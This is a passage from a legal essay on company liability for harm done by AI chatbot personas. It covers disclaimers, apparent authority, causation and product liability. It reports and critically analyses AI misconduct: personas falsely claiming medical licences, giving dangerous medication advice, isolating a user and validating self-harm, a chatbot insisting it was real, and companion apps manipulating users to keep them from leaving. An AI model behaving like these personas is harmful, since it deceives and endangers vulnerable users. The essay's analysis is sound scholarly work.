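| The company stands behind what the persona tells people | Moffatt took the chatbot's refund policy as Air Canada's | Yes |
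| The persona cares about the user | A man thinks his companion misses him | No, because affection gives nobody power to act for a company |

A user's belief in the AI's qualifications matters most for physical injuries, because section 267 of the 1958 Restatement covers people who rely on an apparent agent's care or skill. Dan, who stopped his epilepsy tablets on Clara's advice, would need to show that he trusted her nursing skill as something the company offered him. If he thought of her only as a knowledgeable friend, he would be more like a patient who follows an admired surgeon to whatever hospital the surgeon uses.

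### Knowing that it is software

A user who knows he is talking to software can still reasonably believe it has authority to make promises for the company, though the company will probably argue otherwise. He only needs to believe that the company uses the software to deal with customers, which is usually true. People who buy tickets from machines don't think there is a clerk inside, but they still expect the railway to honour the ticket.

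The objection is stronger when the user believed that the character was qualified. Software can't hold a medical licence, so an adult who knows that Emilie is a program has little excuse for thinking that Pennsylvania licensed her. He could more reasonably believe that somebody had built and tested the character to give sound psychiatric advice. That belief would be much more reasonable about a clinic's AI doctor than about a character on an entertainment site with 18 million of them.

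People don't seem to discount a message much when told that AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message arguing for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. In the group shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Support in that group rose 1.04 points less than in the group shown the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points.

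The study was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance, so it is good evidence about short written arguments. It is weaker evidence about advisors because participants read one message, in July 2024, on a subject few of them had strong views about. The label also called the AI an "expert", which may have cancelled out some distrust.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know the chatbots aren't human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The two researchers warn that reminding isolated users that they're talking to a chatbot could make them feel more alone. Theirs is an opinion paper, so this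 hypothesis still needs to be tested.

In a smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 45 participants grew more attached to an AI. Eighteen said they had developed an emotional attachment, while 21 said they hadn't. Six of the 18 called it a friend they could trust for advice. Users interviewed for another, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), described companions that kept expressing needs, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

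Mobley (2026), in *The Six Harms Doctrine*, calls this gap the "Knowing-Feeling Dissociation" and argues that it substantially weakens the defence of assumption of risk. Under that defence, a person who knowingly accepts a danger can't sue over it. The argument seems right within its limits, because a user can know that she is talking to software without knowing that she may come to depend on it.

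But the objection about authority still stands, because a user can be attached to a companion without believing that it speaks for the company, just as a reader can grieve for a character in a novel without thinking that she speaks for the publisher. The evidence does suggest that notices saying a companion is AI are unlikely to protect users much, since most of them don't believe it is human.

### Warnings about mistakes

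Accuracy warnings address something users are more likely to get wrong. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the warning that ChatGPT displayed: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Their first experiment divided 603 American participants into six groups, most of which read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone.

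Reading the article accounted for about 3.4% of the variation in how much people agreed with its claims. Adding the warning accounted for less than 0.1%, and it didn't significantly change people's general trust in AI either. A 174-word explanation of why AI can be biased or invent things lowered general trust, but people relied on the article just as much.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers told some readers that the article's own evidence was largely incorrect. This correction modestly reduced the article's influence, which disappeared only when they added the general explanation. Groups of about 100 are too small to rule out a slight effect, and an economics article isn't advice about one's own health. Still, this is the best evidence here on the standard warning, because the researchers used its real wording and assigned people to groups at random.

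In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 invented chatbot answers about medical problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Depending on the scenario, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after an answer with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% after an answer without one.

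This overlap can't show that disclaimers are useless, because their wording varied and the researchers didn't test them separately from accuracy and tone. The study also measured only what participants said they would do. Participants trusted inaccurate answers about two points less on a seven-point scale, but 36% still judged a wrong answer about headaches with disturbed vision to be accurate. The researchers decided which answers were wrong without asking a clinician.

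*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) suggests that a disclaimer might even increase trust. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. But the evidence is a school student's survey of 52 mostly well-educated people, and its measure of influence is doubtful because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, close to the 3.26 for texts with one at the top.

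People may also follow advice they don't trust. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that answer questions about workplace security, participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using incorrect advice. One piece of bad advice was to turn off the computer's screen lock. Four participants rated their trust as very low and completed the task anyway. They may have wanted to finish the experiment, but employees and patients also follow instructions to get something done. Someone who follows advice she doesn't trust would lose a claim based on apparent authority, because she didn't believe the appearance of authority.

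A model can also put a warning in the answer itself. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental-health questions. About 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional, rising to 95% when the question came from a patient or caregiver. Only 11% said the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice, rising to 21% for questions about medication. A user who ignored repeated advice to see a doctor would have trouble showing reasonable reliance. A persona may change this, because a model playing a psychiatrist may be less likely to refer the user to another one.

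### Friends and experts

Research on whether a friendly persona raises trust gives mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people a story about a city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for its risks, and an AI assistant then argued against them. With every version of the assistant, most people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. Praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive than the plain version, as did explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies. An assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

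The study had no human adviser making the same arguments, so those reversals may reflect the arguments themselves rather than deference to AI over experts. The story was also invented and had no correct answer.

Other studies suggest that people accept a chatbot's answers more readily when it seems warm. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the chatbot's answer was wrong. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India quickly accepted advice from a chatbot styled as a friend. When the chatbot was styled as the health department, they found it unfamiliar, so they paused and compared its advice with what they knew. However, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found no significant correlation among university students between how human ChatGPT seemed and how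 much they trusted it. They trusted it more when they thought it competent, consistent and clear.

Researchers may disagree partly because they mean different things by warmth, and adding a few emojis doesn't create a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to testing a companion product because participants used the AI over several weeks. AI adjusted to seek a relationship increased reliance, which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who had emotional conversations relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Participants reported their own reliance, so the study can't show how often they followed advice that mattered.

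For expert personas, the most useful evidence is about how a chatbot behaves. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which people read conversations with two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. Many found Max more like a doctor because it prescribed medicines, and they saw advice to rest as a failure to provide treatment. One participant said that their own doctor always gave antibiotics for fever. A chatbot that gives good medical advice can therefore seem less qualified than one that gives bad advice. A user may believe a persona is competent because the model generated a prescription, regardless of how the company described the persona.

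Almost all this research measures trust in the answer or the chatbot, while apparent authority concerns trust in a business behind the chatbot. A user may follow Clara's advice because she seems kind, without trusting any business behind her. The health-department chatbot is closest to the legal question because its persona named an institution, and the workers were more careful with it than with the friend persona.

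### What two courts assumed about users

In the Aesthetify case, the company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The Hamm court held in its judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, that general experience does not establish this. It found that many consumers place special trust in computer-generated answers because people generally see machines as less prone to error than humans. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers distrusted chatbots' answers.

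The judges cited no survey for this, but the experiments support part of what they said. Gallegos and colleagues found that people discounted AI-written text little, if at all. Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people relied on the same article when it was credited to ChatGPT or to a human. Neither result shows that people rely on machines more than on other people.

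A Georgia court was less willing to find a user's belief in a chatbot's claims reasonable in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026), ChatGPT failed several times, then invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

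On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, according to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Judge Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the answer that way. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced fiction. According to the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

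OpenAI would have won anyway, because Walters had no evidence that the company had been less careful than a reasonable publisher, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. The judge refused to find OpenAI negligent just for releasing a product that sometimes errs, because that would amount to strict liability. Goldman therefore thinks the ruling offers limited lessons (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*), but notes that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little point in bringing more.

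The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they seem because the courts applied different tests. The Hamm court asked how a typical prospective patient would understand the chatbot's answer, without requiring proof that any patient had been misled. The Georgia judge asked what one well-informed reader, Riehl, could have believed. Someone with Riehl's doubts would also lose an apparent authority claim, which requires actual belief, but an anxious patient asking Emilie about antidepressants doesn't have his knowledge.

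Two facts limit how much *Walters* helps companion companies. The version of ChatGPT that Riehl used correctly told him that it couldn't open his link. Current assistants routinely search the web and read documents, so a user today would often lack that reason for suspicion. ChatGPT also wasn't playing a character whose role contradicted OpenAI's warnings.

### Whose reasonableness

Both courts considered a person in the user's situation rather than an abstract average adult. The Hamm judges considered an averagely informed, attentive and sensible consumer "in the role of" a prospective patient at a cosmetic clinic, and they required particular care from healthcare businesses. The Georgia judge considered a reader in Riehl's position. The hospital cases are similar, since courts don't expect a man with chest pain to ask who employs the doctor. American consumer law also considers the group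 a seller targets.

On the best reading, a court should ask what a reasonable member of the audience the company addressed would have believed, knowing what this user knew. If the company marketed a companion to teenagers, that person is a reasonable teenager. If it offered the product to everyone, a court would probably start with an ordinary adult, even if some users are much more vulnerable.

**Minors.** Tort law often compares a child's conduct with that of a sensible child of the same age, and the same comparison would suit a child's beliefs. Most adults would doubt that a character found by typing "psychiatry" into a search box had a licence, but a 13-year-old might reasonably assume that a company wouldn't offer a therapist unless a real one were involved. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, cites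 research that children in particular see digital tools as moral and trustworthy. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses accounts relevant to teenagers and describes how emotional support from a companion can turn into attachment and dependence. Such accounts can't show how common this is, and they concern attachment to the companion, which a teenager could feel without holding any belief about the company.

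**People in crisis.** Like emergency patients, people in crisis are in no state to read notices. But an ambulance patient can't choose another doctor, whereas a chatbot user can usually call a crisis line. A court would have to decide whether someone considering suicide could really weigh that alternative. In Dartmouth researchers' 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, participants reported a bond similar to the one people form with a human therapist, according to the psychiatry editorial. Their trust may have been well placed, since Therabot significantly reduced depressive symptoms compared with being on a waiting list. But a user could feel the same bond with an untested product.

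**Delusional users.** A delusion is by definition a belief that a sensible person wouldn't share, so apparent authority is almost useless here, even if the chatbot fed the delusion for months. The editorial discusses Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, as an example of "AI-fueled delusional spirals." Relatives in such a case would do better to claim that the company should have foreseen the danger, because that claim doesn't require the user's belief to be sensible.

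Cases of impairment short of delusion are harder to decide. A stroke had left Wongbandue impaired, and an ordinary adult might have doubted that the chatbot, Billie, was real. A court could ask what an ordinary person would have believed after the chatbot's repeated assurances that she was real, but this would only establish that he reasonably thought she was human.

### When the persona contradicts the warning

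If the hospital cases apply, a disclaimer can defeat a claim even if it did not change what anyone believed. Rhea Sampson lost her case in Texas because of signs she hadn't seen and forms she hadn't read. A Texas judge might well treat Character.AI's notice that its characters are fictional the same way. Experiments showing that people ignore such notices would then be irrelevant.

However, nobody at the hospital had contradicted Sampson's forms. If she had asked a nurse whether the doctor was on the hospital's staff and the nurse had said yes, the hospital would have told her two different things. Character.AI's users are in a similar position when Emilie claims to have a licence. Her claim comes after a general notice that looks the same in every chat, and it answers the user's own question. According to the psychiatry editorial, consumer groups complained in 2025 that the warnings from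 Character.AI and Meta were small and vague. A persona could also explain the notice away if the user asked about it.

The findings of Spearing and colleagues fit this account, since a general warning had no measurable effect but a correction of the particular article had some. The conflict appears within one of Denecke and Gabarron's invented answers, which told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. About 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. But 77% had also judged the advice inaccurate, so its obvious error may have put them on guard more than the disclaimer did.

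The company's best reply is that, under agency law, an agent can't enlarge her own authority, so Emilie couldn't cancel a limit that Character Technologies had announced. This argument works if a court treats Emilie as a separate agent. If her words are the company's own, the company has made two conflicting statements, and the court must decide which one a reasonable user would believe. The tribunal in *Moffatt* faced that choice and sided with the customer.

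Disclaimers would protect companies better if they addressed the user's specific belief. A user told that a persona is AI could still believe that a clinician has checked its advice, and a warning that it can make mistakes would apply equally to a licensed doctor. The clearest correction would be to tell the user, when they ask about a licence, that the character has none and that nobody with medical training reviews what it writes. A user who kept relying on the character after that would have a weak claim.

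## How a believed persona leads to a compensable injury

Even if a user reasonably trusted a persona for months, courts will not compensate her for the mistaken belief alone. She must show that the persona did something wrongful while acting in the role the company gave it, that she relied on that role, and that the wrong caused a loss the law compensates.

Suppose a hospital presents an independent doctor as its own. If he carelessly misreads a patient's heart trace and she has a heart attack, the hospital may have to pay. If he sells her a car with bad brakes, the hospital owes nothing, because selling cars isn't part of a hospital doctor's role. If he misreads the trace but she dies of an unrelated infection, his carelessness didn't cause the death.

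In the two hypothetical cases below, the company wrote the persona, so nobody can blame a third party for it. The numbering follows the elements a claimant would have to prove.

### Hypothetical A: the psychiatrist

A company sells a mental-health app under its own name and advertises "Dr Hale, your psychiatrist". Maya, a subscriber, takes lithium for bipolar disorder and complains that it makes her hands shake. Dr Hale replies that she has been stable long enough to stop taking the drug, and she stops that night. Doctors normally reduce lithium gradually, because stopping suddenly can bring the illness back. Three weeks later, during a severe manic episode, Maya climbs onto a roof, falls and breaks her hip.

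1. Dr Hale is software, so Maya would argue that its words are the company's own, or that it is an "other actor" that can have apparent authority.
2. The company created the appearance. It chose the title and sells the service under its own name, much as a clinic does.
3. Maya believed that the company was giving her psychiatric care, and she believed it because of the company's advertising.
4. Her belief was probably reasonable, unless a clear notice had told her that no clinician checked Dr Hale's advice.
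5. She relied on Dr Hale's apparent skill when she stopped the tablets. In a strict state, she might also have to show that she would have ignored the same advice from an ordinary chatbot.
6. A psychiatrist who told a patient to stop lithium overnight, without asking about earlier episodes or contacting the prescriber, would probably be careless.
7. Courts compensate broken hips. Maya would still need a medical expert to show that stopping the lithium caused the episode.

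Apart from the dispute over software's legal status, this is close to an ordinary hospital case. The bad advice is the kind of act the company made Dr Hale appear entitled to perform, as section 7.08 requires.

### Hypothetical B: the partner

Another company sells "Leo", a boyfriend persona. Nina, 19, talks to Leo every evening for five months. Leo complains when she sees her friends and tells her that they don't love her as he does, and she gradually stops seeing them. When she writes that she has thought about hurting herself, Leo replies that this proves how deeply she feels. She injures herself and spends a week in hospital.

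1. Leo's status as software causes the same difficulty as Dr Hale's.
2. The company wrote Leo, but it presented him as a boyfriend, and a boyfriend doesn't represent a business.
3. Nina believed that Leo loved her. She probably had no belief about the company at all.
4. Even if her belief in his love was reasonable, it wasn't a belief about his authority.
5. Nina arranged her life around Leo, but she wasn't relying on professional care or skill, as section 267 requires.
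6. A human boyfriend who sulks about his girlfriend's friends commits no legal wrong. Encouraging her to hurt herself could be one.
7. Nina could claim for the hospital stay if she proved the rest of her case. The months of loneliness are harder to claim for, and the company would argue that she caused the injury herself.

Nina's claim fails mainly because a friend or partner doesn't exercise authority on anyone's behalf or provide a professional service. Maya left a medical decision to someone who appeared qualified to make it, whereas Nina was influenced by someone she loved. That influence can be more dangerous, but the law of apparent agency doesn't cover it.

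Ordinary employer liability wouldn't require Nina to have believed anything about the company. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest that the instructions a company gives its AI could define the scope of the AI's job, so broader instructions would make the company liable for more of what the AI does. If the company told its model to act as a devoted and jealous boyfriend, Leo's complaints about Nina's friends would fall within that job. She would still have to show that the messages were wrongful.

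Nina's case could also be more like Maya's if the company had advertised Leo as a boyfriend who could help with anxiety. Nina could then say that she relied on that help, at least for Leo's replies about self-harm.

### What counts as the chatbot's wrong

Software has no intentions and owes no duties, so a court needs some other way to decide whether a reply was wrongful. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes holding the company that provides a chatbot liable if a human would be liable for giving the same advice. The company would keep any defence the human would have had, including free speech. MacCarthy has proposed a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which the manufacturer pays if a reasonable human driver would have avoided the accident.

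This test suits Dr Hale because courts already have a standard for psychiatrists. Malpractice is carelessness judged by what a competent member of the profession would have done, and the patient usually proves it through an expert witness. People who pose as professionals generally have to meet the profession's standard, so the company couldn't argue for a lower one by saying it employed no psychiatrists. ACSH's *If Your Shrink is a Psychopathic ChatBot, Can You Sue for Malpractice?*, an opinion article, argues that the programmers of therapist chatbots should face the liability, regulation and insurance that apply to therapists.

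However, malpractice requires bad advice, not only a false title. A patient whose fake psychiatrist gave sound advice may have been deceived, but she wasn't injured by poor treatment. The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* points out that Pennsylvania, in its case over Emilie, doesn't contend that the replies were clinically inaccurate.

The same essay explains why it can be hard to tell when a persona without a professional title has started to provide treatment. Therapists treat people largely by talking, so a chatbot can move from ordinary conversation into assessment and therapy without crossing a clear line. The usual signs of treatment, such as an appointment or a clinic, are missing. If Leo had spent weeks leading Nina through exercises for depression, she could argue that the company owed her the care expected of a therapist for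 that part of the relationship.

For most of Leo's messages, though, MacCarthy's test would favour the company, because people are rarely liable for being bad partners. There are extreme exceptions, such as Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts judge convicted of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 after she pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide. Leo's replies about self-harm might be close enough to Carter's conduct to count as wrongful, but his complaints about the user's friends wouldn't be.

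Comparing Leo with a human boyfriend seems too generous to the company, which is selling a product and, unlike a boyfriend, can test Leo's messages in advance and learn from thousands of other relationships. Ayres and Balkin (2024) account for this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions, and would hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. If a reasonable person would know that a program may hurt its users, whoever hosts it would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Nina could rely on that duty without comparing Leo to a human.

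Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with AI. A company that uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first, would owe the highest standard of care. But this principle is hard to apply to Dr Hale, because they compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist. If a court treated Dr Hale the same way, Maya would have to show that the company had trained or tested the persona badly. A patient suing a clinic over its employed psychiatrist's mistake does not have to prove a similar failure by the clinic, so the company would get a lighter duty by replacing the psychiatrist with AI.

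Some claims require proof that the defendant meant to cause harm or knew that it would. Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Gervais and Nay instead argue that a company's deliberate design choice can stand in for intent. In their example, a company programs a chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it, and the chatbot does so by exploiting their emotional vulnerabilities. They call the resulting harm a successful execution of the design goal. This reasoning seems sound for the time users lose, but weaker for an injury like Nina's. A company that wants users to stay longer has no interest in putting them in hospital, so Nina would do better to argue that the company was careless or reckless about that risk.

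### Proving that the advice caused the injury

A lawsuit filed in California on 27 October 2026 resembles Maya's case. Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy, averaged more than 1,500 messages a week to ChatGPT in 2025. With its help she cut her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams towards zero, and she later died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed the schedule for reducing the drug, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Their claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, include product liability, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy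 Drug* (2026).

The parents would have trouble arguing apparent authority, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant and not as a neurologist. They also have to prove causation, which no court has yet considered. Doctors said the reduction was unsafe and could trigger seizures, but sudden unexpected death also kills some people who take their medicine as prescribed. Experts will have to say how much the reduction raised the risk for someone whose epilepsy was already severe.

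The claimant usually has to show that the injury would not have happened without the wrong. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing the user's life with the companion to life without it and to life with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is closer to the legal question. Maya needs to show that she would have kept taking lithium if Dr Hale had given competent advice. She doesn't need to show that she would have been well without the app. If she had already decided to stop taking lithium and only wanted someone to agree with her, she could lose.

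Chat records could make it easier to prove what was said than in an ordinary malpractice case, where the patient and doctor often remember a conversation differently. Yao would make the complete, timestamped log the main evidence. If a company kept no proper log, a court could presume that the missing record would have hurt the company's case. But the log can't show what a user did after reading a reply, or what her friends and doctors were telling her at the time.

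Courts also limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, but a developer can't predict every false answer its model will give. According to Yao, Lior argues that courts could ask only whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps show that the company owed a duty of care, but doubts that it can settle how to divide the blame between the company and others. This dispute would do little to help Dr Hale's company, since anyone who offers a psychiatrist should expect patients to ask about stopping their medicine.

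The jury could also blame Maya for not calling the doctor who prescribed the lithium. Most states would then reduce her compensation by her share of the fault, and some would award her nothing if she was mostly to blame. Yao would make a user's share depend partly on what the product said about its uncertainty. Maya would then carry less of the blame if Dr Hale presented the advice as settled fact than if the reply had told her to check with her prescriber first.

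### When the user harms herself

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions when the defendant's wrong caused a mental state in which the person couldn't control their actions, or when the defendant had a duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital or jail does. Some courts simply ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the suicide.

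A psychiatrist persona fits the exception for protective duties better than a partner does, because protecting patients from themselves is part of a psychiatrist's job. If a patient told Dr Hale about suicidal thoughts and the persona responded badly, the patient's family could argue that the company had taken on the responsibility it advertised. The Hastings Center essay describes a study in which several AI models and therapy chatbots, including a "Licensed CBT Therapist" on Character.AI, mishandled psychiatric emergencies.

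Nina's family would have to argue that Leo's messages caused her state of mind, or that the company should have foreseen what she would do. The suit over Sewell Setzer's death offers some support for the second argument. According to Gervais and Nay, the judge reasoned that the defendants knew or should have known that users could become emotionally dependent. But the judge was deciding only whether the suit could continue, so the court hadn't tested the evidence. A company can also foresee that users will become dependent without foreseeing that one will die.

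OpenAI blamed a California boy's suicide on "misuse" of its technology, according to a Guardian headline cited in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). This defence shifts responsibility to the user. A court would have to decide whether a teenager's conversations about suicide are misuse or something the company should have planned for.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT affirms its users, names five people aged 16 to 48 whose suicides in 2025 have been linked to the chatbot. It describes replies assuring users that the chatbot was present, listening and seeing. Those replies could help the families, because a company will find it harder to deny that a user was in its care if its product kept promising to look after that user. However, the study takes its account of the conversations from lawsuits, and the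 families' lawyers presumably chose the most damaging passages.

### How companion apps hold on to their users

Nina would need evidence that companion products can pull people away from the rest of their lives. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

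On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to farewells (37.4%) used emotional manipulation. Some implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by leaving, and others described physically holding the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract calls the farewells "real", but software wrote the users' side of each conversation.

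De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes, sent a prewritten goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. After a polite farewell, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective manipulative reply, which begged them not to go, kept them for 42 seconds.

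The researchers attributed the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and found that 75.4% of the participants in them repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

People barely objected to the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how much the company deserved to be sued on a 100-point scale. The promise scored 17, the same as a neutral goodbye, while a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm scored 37. In an interview with Karpas, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. When users do notice it,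 curiosity is less likely to keep them in the conversation, according to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). Users who don't notice may never think to complain or sue.

These experiments don't show that anyone was injured. The participants were paid adults in a single session, and the most effective reply kept them less than a minute and a half longer. De Freitas and colleagues leave psychological harm and the effects on teenagers to future research. They also don't know whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or the models learned them in training, which matters for any claim that depends on a company's intent. Nina could use the study to show that companion apps often discourage users from leaving, and the example of Flourish to show that they don't have to, but she couldn't use the study to prove that Leo's messages caused her to lose her friends.

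Research on well-being is more relevant to her injury, but the results conflict. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained use predicted lower well-being, because people had less contact with others. This supports Nina's account, although a survey can't fully separate the companion's effect from the effect of whatever made people turn to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot for companionship in the first place.

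Randomised trials avoid that problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The review also describes a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 30 of whom reported, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

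An average effect of zero doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, and *CoMPASS* (2026) cites several studies in which a subgroup of users became increasingly dependent. But a trial of 183 people is too small to detect rare injuries, so Nina's lawyers would have to prove her case mostly from her own chat log and medical records. The company's expert would tell the jury that companions don't make the average user lonelier.

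### Emotional harm without physical injury

Suppose Nina had become isolated and miserable but never hurt herself. American courts readily compensate distress that accompanies a bodily injury, but they are cautious about distress alone. To recover for distress caused by carelessness, a plaintiff usually has to show that she was in physical danger, that she saw a close relative injured, or, in some states, that the distress made her physically ill. To recover for intentional infliction of distress, she must prove that the defendant acted outrageously and either intended the distress or recklessly caused it.

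These limits exclude much of what worries researchers about companions. Knox and colleagues list reduced autonomy, weaker social belonging and worse relationships with other people among the possible harms. A court wouldn't normally award damages for any of these alone. *CoMPASS* cites research reporting that users of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI grieved when companies changed the model behind their companions. Their grief may be severe, but a company usually commits no legal wrong by updating its own product.

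Nina's best argument would come from a newer rule in the American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, which allows compensation for serious emotional harm when the carelessness occurs in an activity or relationship especially likely to cause such harm. Older cases involved telegraph companies that wrongly reported a death and undertakers who mishandled a body. A therapy persona seems to fit the rule easily because the service deals with the user's mental health. A partner persona might fit too, since the company is selling an emotional relationship. Nina would still have to show serious harm, such as diagnosed depression, and not just a period of unhappiness.

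### Harm to people who never used the product

If Maya had driven during her manic episode and hit a cyclist, the cyclist could not bring a claim based on apparent agency, because he had never heard of Dr Hale and so couldn't have relied on the persona's appearance. He would have to argue that the company was careless towards people on the road. States disagree about whether human doctors owe a duty to people whom their patients injure in this way. Ayres and Balkin would extend a host's duty of care to foreseeable harm to third parties, which would help him.

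MacCarthy's test would have a different effect if a user threatened someone. In many states, a therapist who learns that a patient seriously intends to hurt an identifiable person must take steps to protect that person. If a user told Dr Hale that he planned to attack his mother, the company could therefore be liable for failing to act. If he told Leo, the test would probably impose no duty, because friends and partners generally don't have to warn anyone. The company would have received the same message in both cases, and could screen both products for threats equally well.

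Families who sue after a death are in a better position than the cyclist because a wrongful-death claim generally depends on whether the person who died could have sued. Wan's parents therefore don't have to show that they relied on ChatGPT themselves.

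## Product liability, negligence and the free-speech defence

Most families suing over a chatbot have argued that the company sold a dangerous product, not that the persona spoke for the company. This approach would suit Nina, who injured herself after her boyfriend persona, Leo, told her that her thoughts of self-harm proved how deeply she felt, because it doesn't require her to have held any belief about the company behind Leo, and she had none.

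### Defects, warnings and care

A product has a design defect if the design shared by every copy makes it unreasonably dangerous. Courts use two main tests. Under the first, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits, often by asking whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. Liability is usually strict, so once the claimant has proved the defect, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a claimant who shows that the design caused her injury can make the company prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

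In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. She must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference, for instance because she would have stopped using the product.

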